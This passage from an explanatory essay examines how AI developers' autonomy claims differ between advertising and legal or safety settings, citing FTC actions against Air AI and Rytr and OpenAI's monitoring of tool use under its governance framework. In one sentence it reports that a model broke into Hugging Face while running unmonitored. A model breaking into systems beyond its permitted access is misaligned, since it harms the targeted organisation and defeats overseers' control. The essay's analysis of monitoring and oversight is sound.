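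In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold conversational AI as a replacement for human sales and customer service staff. The complaint focused on allegedly false promises about business growth, earnings and refunds, which are usually easier to disprove than claims about autonomy. The FTC could therefore win without showing how autonomous the software was.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, after concluding that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case was about what customers might do with the tool rather than false claims about its abilities, so setting the order aside doesn't give companies permission to overstate what their agents can do alone.

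### Opposite incentives

A company benefits from a high estimate of autonomy when it sells a product and from a low estimate when it defends a lawsuit or argues that a model is safe. California's case against Tesla involved much the same conflict.

Safety ratings don't always follow this pattern. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the rating required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company had also paused some training for two weeks. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The monitoring and the pause suggest that publicity wasn't the main motive, although calling a model "too dangerous to release normally" could also advertise its abilities.

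A low estimate can also be an honest mistake and still leave a system unmonitored. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The example agent's developer could advertise it as autonomous and also write in a safety document that a person approves every command, which is true under the default settings. Readers can compare such claims only if the developer states which settings each one applies to.

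The FTC's demand for evidence would be hardest to meet for the advertisement. The hypothetical test results would support a claim that the agent "repairs most login pages unaided". The developer would find it much harder to support "autonomous software engineer", because an unsupervised software engineer must also judge when it would be wrong to delete a client's database.
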